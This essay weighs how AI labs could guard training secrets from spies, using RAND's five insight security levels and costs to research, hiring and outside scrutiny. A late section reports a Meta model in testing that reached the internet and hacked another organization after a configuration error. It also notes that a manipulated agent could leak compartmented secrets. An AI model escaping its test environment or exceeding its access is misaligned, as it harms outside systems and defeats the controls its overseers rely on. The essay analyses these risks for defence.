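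American labs have a strong motive to expose thefts by Chinese competitors, and they have complained loudly about distillation. Their researchers can also read the detailed papers that Chinese labs publish, and would probably recognize a stolen method, much as Mark Chen recognized ideas in DeepSeek's paper that OpenAI had also found. This makes it less likely that a Chinese lab has stolen a major method and then published it, but researchers could not spot a stolen method this way if the thief kept it secret. A lab may also be more willing to complain about dishonest customers than to tell its investors that a spy has stolen its best work.

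The people who run AI labs don't assume that nothing has been stolen just because they haven't detected a theft. Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*, on Amodei's appearance at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, reports that he assumed spies had already had some success, though his own wording was more cautious. Anthropic has asked the US government for closer cooperation, including with American and allied intelligence agencies. Those agencies may listen in on the people who ordered a theft and learn of it when the lab has noticed nothing. They would also have good reason to keep it secret, because announcing it could reveal how they found out.

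Better evidence of copying could still appear in public. Training recipes contain many arbitrary choices, such as an odd threshold or an unusual order of steps, that work no better than the alternatives. Two teams that solve the same problem separately will often arrive at the same main idea, but they are unlikely to make many of the same arbitrary choices. A lab that found its own arbitrary choices in a rival's code or published recipe would have a much stronger case than one that found only the same idea. No American lab has publicly reported such a match.

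## What experts say protection would take and what it would cost

To stop thefts that leave no trace, a lab would have to guard conversations and memories as well as files. In a July 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five insight security levels (ISLs) for doing this, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. The upper levels would change a lab's daily work so much that the experts they consulted disagreed about whether the protection would be worth it.

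### How RAND set the levels

The levels are based mainly on the judgment of 20 experts. Ten met for two days in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. The experts rated which attackers could carry out each kind of attack and which protections would reduce the risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compared the two sets of ratings to find draft levels that were too weak or too strict, then adjusted them. They also interviewed eight experts and studied documented thefts.

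Three of the 20 experts specialized in attacks through human sources, and most of the others in computer or hardware security. Only one specialized in AI research, and only one in AI safety. The group therefore probably knew much more about how secrets leak than about how much research slows down when colleagues can't talk freely.

The resulting list has 44 routes of attack in nine categories, including malicious code, stolen passwords, surveillance, break-ins, suppliers and human sources. Thirty-eight of the routes come from RAND's earlier study of model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added the other six mainly because people can pass on an insight by talking about it or letting someone see a screen.

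The workshop participants worried most about human sources, including employees who give information away without meaning to. The experts thought even an amateur could exploit former employees, exposed passwords or badly configured systems, because such attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

An insight is harder to guard if it is short, many employees need it, it exists in several forms, or outsiders can see its effects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Because each form of an insight can leak in its own way, they describe a full set of protections for each level rather than matching protections to types of insight.

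### The attacker at each level

RAND defines its attackers by the people, time and money they can put into one operation.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
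| ISL4 | Leading intelligence services in a standard operation | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| ISL5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The insiders at ISL3 are an exception, since they have far less money than a crime syndicate but already have access.

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the most capable countries can run more than 100 ISL4-level operations each year. If Amodei is right that some secrets are worth $100 million, a state could justify spending $10 million to steal one even if the chance of success were only slightly above 10 percent. A lab that believes its secrets are that valuable should therefore expect attacks that ISL3 is not enough to stop.

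Even ISL5 falls short of the perfect security assumed in the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations.

### One researcher's question

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary lab that has a secret training recipe that saves a lot of compute. At this lab, Dr. Chen, who works on a different team that selects training data, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

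In a lab with no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1, the lab encrypts its communications and requires more than a password to log in, but any employee can still open the recipe, and so can an attacker who takes over one employee's account.

At ISL2, Chen asks her manager, who contacts the head of the recipe team. The head sends a summary that answers her question without revealing the recipe. This need-to-know sharing relies on managers' judgment. The lab also trains staff on what not to say and follows a set procedure when people leave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider these measures cheap for the protection they give and think many labs may already have them.

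At ISL3, the teams become formal compartments with code names and separate nondisclosure agreements. A member of the recipe team prepares the summary. The lab's systems record the transfer and raise an alert because it is the first between those two compartments. Staff can't use their own devices for research, and the lab screens new employees and watches for unusual account activity. Staff notice the restrictions, but defense contractors already work under similar ones.

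ISL4 requires two people on the recipe team to approve the request. Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked, and software tracks any document she derives from it. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who breaks into her team's servers learns nothing about the recipe. The secure areas have no wireless internet, and guards may search people as they leave. Staff need approval for foreign travel and have to report relationships that could expose them to pressure. Some must take vacations so that a replacement has a chance to notice anything suspicious.

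At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. She sends her question through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people supervise its transfer to her building on a storage device. Nobody works on the secrets from home, and some staff may have to live on site. The lab limits travel and restricts the most sensitive insights to people with security clearances from a single country.

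The scenario makes compartmentalization look easier than it would be, because Chen already knows what to ask and needs only one summary. Researchers often learn what to ask only after seeing the details, and Chen would have to repeat the whole process for every follow-up question. She would also miss anything useful that the summary left out.

The upper levels can take years to introduce because they involve building secure facilities, vetting staff and finding separate suppliers for different compartments. Some measures would probably require government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore advise labs that might need ISL4 or ISL5 to start planning before they know whether they will.

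### What RAND does not estimate

The levels describe how to reduce leaks, but not how to decide whether a particular secret is worth the effort. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a lab should consider an insight's "shelf life", or how soon rivals would find it themselves, but they don't estimate this or put a value on individual insights. A lab could therefore reach ISL5 to protect secrets that its rivals were about to find anyway.

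Sytsma, also at RAND, examines a related question with an economic model in which people weigh the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. As reproducing a capability gets cheaper, more people find it worthwhile. A lab that keeps a secret from one well-funded rival today may therefore still fail to keep it from the much larger group that can afford to look for it later. The model is simplified and doesn't estimate when others would reproduce any particular insight.

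Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also don't estimate how much each ISL would slow research or rank the measures within a level. Those estimates would matter a great deal to a lab deciding what to spend money on, because two measures at the same level may slow research by very different amounts and so have very different break-even points.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts mostly agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, on the importance of vetting and monitoring staff, and on compartmentalization as the basis for protecting insights. They disagreed about physical defenses such as soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted these were necessary or worth the money, while most from intelligence considered them essential for defending against a state.

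Measures that would hurt productivity were even more controversial. People who wanted strong security and people who worried about the expense generally agreed that the threat was real and that protection would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the expense for a particular lab. The answer depends on how valuable the lab's secrets are and how long they would last, so learning more about spies would not settle the disagreement.

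### What the labs have changed

OpenAI's known security measures come from different levels. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which draws on a July 2025 Financial Times report, describes "tenting", which limits information about a project to people admitted to it. OpenAI also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas, disconnected some systems from outside networks, and blocked internet access by default on others. The changes reportedly sped up after DeepSeek released R1, but The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* notes that OpenAI called them part of a general investment in security and denied reacting to a particular incident.

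Tenting resembles the formal compartments of ISL3, while RAND lists fingerprint scans and isolated networks under ISL4. Using these measures doesn't put OpenAI at ISL4, because each level also requires everything in the levels below it.

OpenAI had already used tenting for o1, which meant that only colleagues with access could discuss the project. This weakens the argument that OpenAI protected o1 too poorly for the DeepSeek episode to be a fair test of secrecy. But the protection was clearly imperfect, since reports about Q* reached the press.

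The labs don't always separate the protection of insights from the protection of weights. The Decoder describes OpenAI's offline systems as a way to keep weights from leaking, whereas tenting restricts knowledge. Anthropic's May 2025 security standard concerned the theft of model weights, and Amodei asked the government that year for help with stolen methods. RAND allows that a lab might choose ISL4-type protection for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights if it considers the weights a likelier target.

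Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that researchers needed several approvals before publishing. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field.

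Neither company is known to have adopted anything like ISL5's travel rules. DeepSeek may have come closer, since its employees reportedly have to hand over their passports and can't travel freely abroad. Yet it published R1's method for anyone to use. DeepSeek may see its people as more valuable than that method, or the passport rule may reflect the government's priorities more than the company's.

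### Slower research

OpenAI's staff soon ran into the drawbacks of compartmentalization. One person told the Financial Times, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing." The company later gave more people access to the specific information they needed. That may have weakened protection slightly, but it suggests a lab can loosen rules that prove too strict without abandoning them.

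A lab that divides its researchers into closed groups will unavoidably lose some useful conversations. Among 100 researchers who can all talk to each other, there are 4,950 possible pairs. Dividing them into ten closed groups of ten leaves 450, a drop of 91 percent. Most of the lost conversations would never have happened or would have been useless. But the lab can't know in advance which ones would have solved a problem, and it can't measure afterward how many ideas it missed.

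Aschenbrenner replies that a protected lead is worth some lost speed. Defenders of security can also point out that need-to-know sharing and better procedures for departing employees cost little. This is a good argument for ISL2 and much of ISL3. Using it to justify isolated buildings for every researcher would require evidence about how much they would slow research, which neither RAND nor the labs have provided.

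### Losing researchers

ISL5 would be especially hard on American labs because so many of their researchers come from abroad. MacroPolo's figures imply that more than 60 percent of the top AI researchers working in the United States are from other countries. A clearance rule wouldn't exclude all of them, since some have probably become citizens and could qualify, but it might still discourage people who could easily find work elsewhere.

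A researcher who leaves because of a new clearance rule can also take years of experience to a competitor, perhaps in another country, which is the kind of loss the rule was supposed to prevent. RAND suggests limiting the rule to certain insights. This is sensible if a few dozen people can work on those insights separately from the rest of the lab, but it helps much less if the same methods are used throughout the training process.

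DeepMind's experience suggests that publication rules may also drive people away, though the evidence is weak. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites data from the company Zeki showing that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about two to one. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules.

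Several other things changed over those three years. Current and former employees told Nolan about high pay at rival labs, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and Google's demand for products. Anthropic, which also keeps its best methods private, hired 22 people for each one who left in 2025, so researchers evidently don't avoid all secretive labs. They may mind secrecy more when a lab they joined in order to publish later restricts publishing.

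The departures also limit what an embargo can protect. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 60 percent went to three direct competitors: 25 percent to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Non-compete agreements could delay such moves. DeepMind can use them in London because English courts will enforce reasonable ones, but its San Francisco rivals lack that option at home because California courts will not. A year's delay would outlast many of the leads measured so far, but recruits might demand higher pay to accept it.

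### Less published research

Secrecy can also suppress work that has little to do with protecting a lead. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind had held back studies that made Google's models look weaker and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Other labs and users could have learned from that work without being able to copy a training method. Withholding it may protect a company's reputation or avoid a dispute with a rival, which are separate aims from keeping an algorithmic secret.

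The head of the start-up Iris.ai warned that DeepMind's research restrictions would stifle AI innovation (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Iris.ai benefits from free research, so it has a reason to oppose the change. Still, Google published the transformer in a public paper, and withholding such research makes it harder for everyone, including Google, to build on other people's discoveries.

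An embargo is a compromise. Suppose a secret would last L months on average if the lab never published it, with the same chance of losing it each month. If the lab publishes after six months, the expected lead is

L × (1 − e^(−6/L)) months

The embargo preserves 4.7 months of the lead from a secret that would last 12 months on average. For a secret that would last four, it preserves 3.1 months, or more than three quarters of the possible lead. A lab therefore gives up little of its lead by delaying publication instead of keeping the method secret when its secrets wouldn't have lasted long anyway, and other researchers still get to read the paper. Permanent secrecy makes more sense for the few methods that rivals would take years to find.

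Labs could also review safety research separately. A paper on how a model deceives its testers may contain a commercially valuable detail, but the lab can often remove it and still publish the finding. Reviewers may reject too much, however, if they are blamed for leaks but never for warnings that go unpublished.

### Less outside scrutiny

When a lab keeps a model internal, outsiders lose access to the model itself as well as to any paper about it. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading labs, universities and other organizations for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the twenty who clearly addressed whether labs would release models capable of speeding up AI research, ten expected labs to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave more qualified answers.

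Participants raised concerns about competitors in 12 interviews. A lab that sells access to its best automated AI researcher also helps its rivals do research. In ten interviews, participants argued that scarce computing power would be worth more inside the lab than in a product sold to customers. In six, they worried about capabilities spreading, for example through distillation. The security reasons for protecting a training method can therefore also lead a lab to withhold the model.

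The strongest pressure against withholding models was money, which came up in ten interviews. Labs have to show investors growing revenue, and a company that withholds its best model may lose customers to one that doesn't. One participant thought a lab might keep its best model private and sell smaller models distilled from it, which would bring in money while revealing little to the public about what the lab could do.

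These numbers don't represent experts as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk may have been unusually interested in the subject. They also used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the answers into categories. Their abstract gives a higher count, 17 of 25, for a broader expectation that labs or governments would increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use. On either count, many participants expected internal use, and participants often worried about power concentrating in a few hands and progress speeding up out of public view.

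Nearly all the participants favored some form of transparency. A lab can report what its models can do, how it tests them and what has gone wrong without explaining how it trains them. The embedded evaluators Amodei has proposed could check those reports from inside. At ISL5, though, evaluators would need clearances, and each might see only one compartment. To judge the lab as a whole, at least a few outsiders would need access to multiple compartments that security is meant to keep separate.

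Tighter security could also frighten employees who want to report a danger, because at ISL4 a lab reviews what staff publish and may monitor their communications. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protections from ISL2 onward. These would have to let employees reach someone outside the company's management, because otherwise the people responsible for a problem could control who hears about it.

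### When AI agents write the code

If AI agents write most of a lab's code, fewer employees may need to know the details of each method. That should reduce leaks through people, since agents don't change employers or discuss their work socially. But an agent may have access to more of the lab's work than any single employee. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access could reveal one team's secrets to someone on another. An employee could then learn how a method works by asking the assistant instead of her manager.

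A lab could give each agent only the permissions of the person it is helping. This would preserve the compartments but make the agent less useful for finding connections between teams. Alternatively, a trusted agent could write the summary that passes from one team to the next. Chen might then get her answer in minutes, even at ISL3 or ISL4. But anyone who could manipulate that agent could use it to get information out of every compartment it serves.

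Training an agent on the lab's own code creates a further risk, because the model may learn the lab's secrets and repeat them to users. RAND calls for control over such training from ISL2 onward. A lab could keep a specially trained version for internal use. But anyone who stole its weights would get some of the lab's methods along with a model capable of research, so protecting weights and protecting insights would largely require the same measures.

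Agents also change how much strict security slows developers. ISL4 bars coding assistants that send sensitive information to an outside supplier. A leading lab can run its own model in-house, but a smaller developer that depends on outside agents might have to give them up for secret work, which could slow it far more than the 10 percent Aschenbrenner had in mind.

The agents themselves may get past the barriers. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that a Meta model in development reached the internet and hacked another organization's system after an outside testing company made a configuration mistake. There is no indication that the model took any of Meta's training secrets. But an agent with such secrets could carry them out if it escaped its test environment, and a lab that lets outsiders test its models has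 to rely partly on the testers' security.

Containing AI agents has already slowed research at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was still holding back many research tasks involving its Astra model or cybersecurity until they met a stricter standard. Two weeks is about 4 percent of a year, but the pause covered only part of OpenAI's work. OpenAI took these steps to control a dangerous model, not to protect its methods. Some of the same measures, such as isolated systems and close monitoring, could do both, so a lab that had already bought them to control its agents would need to spend less on protecting its methods.

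AI could also make defenses cheaper. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, argues that models will help defenders find and fix flaws, write more secure code and prove mathematically that software is safe. ISL5 calls for such proofs in the systems that run the most sensitive work, and producing them has traditionally taken a lot of expert labor. Brockman has an obvious interest in this prediction, but it is plausible for software. AI offers much less help with the human sources that worried RAND's experts most.
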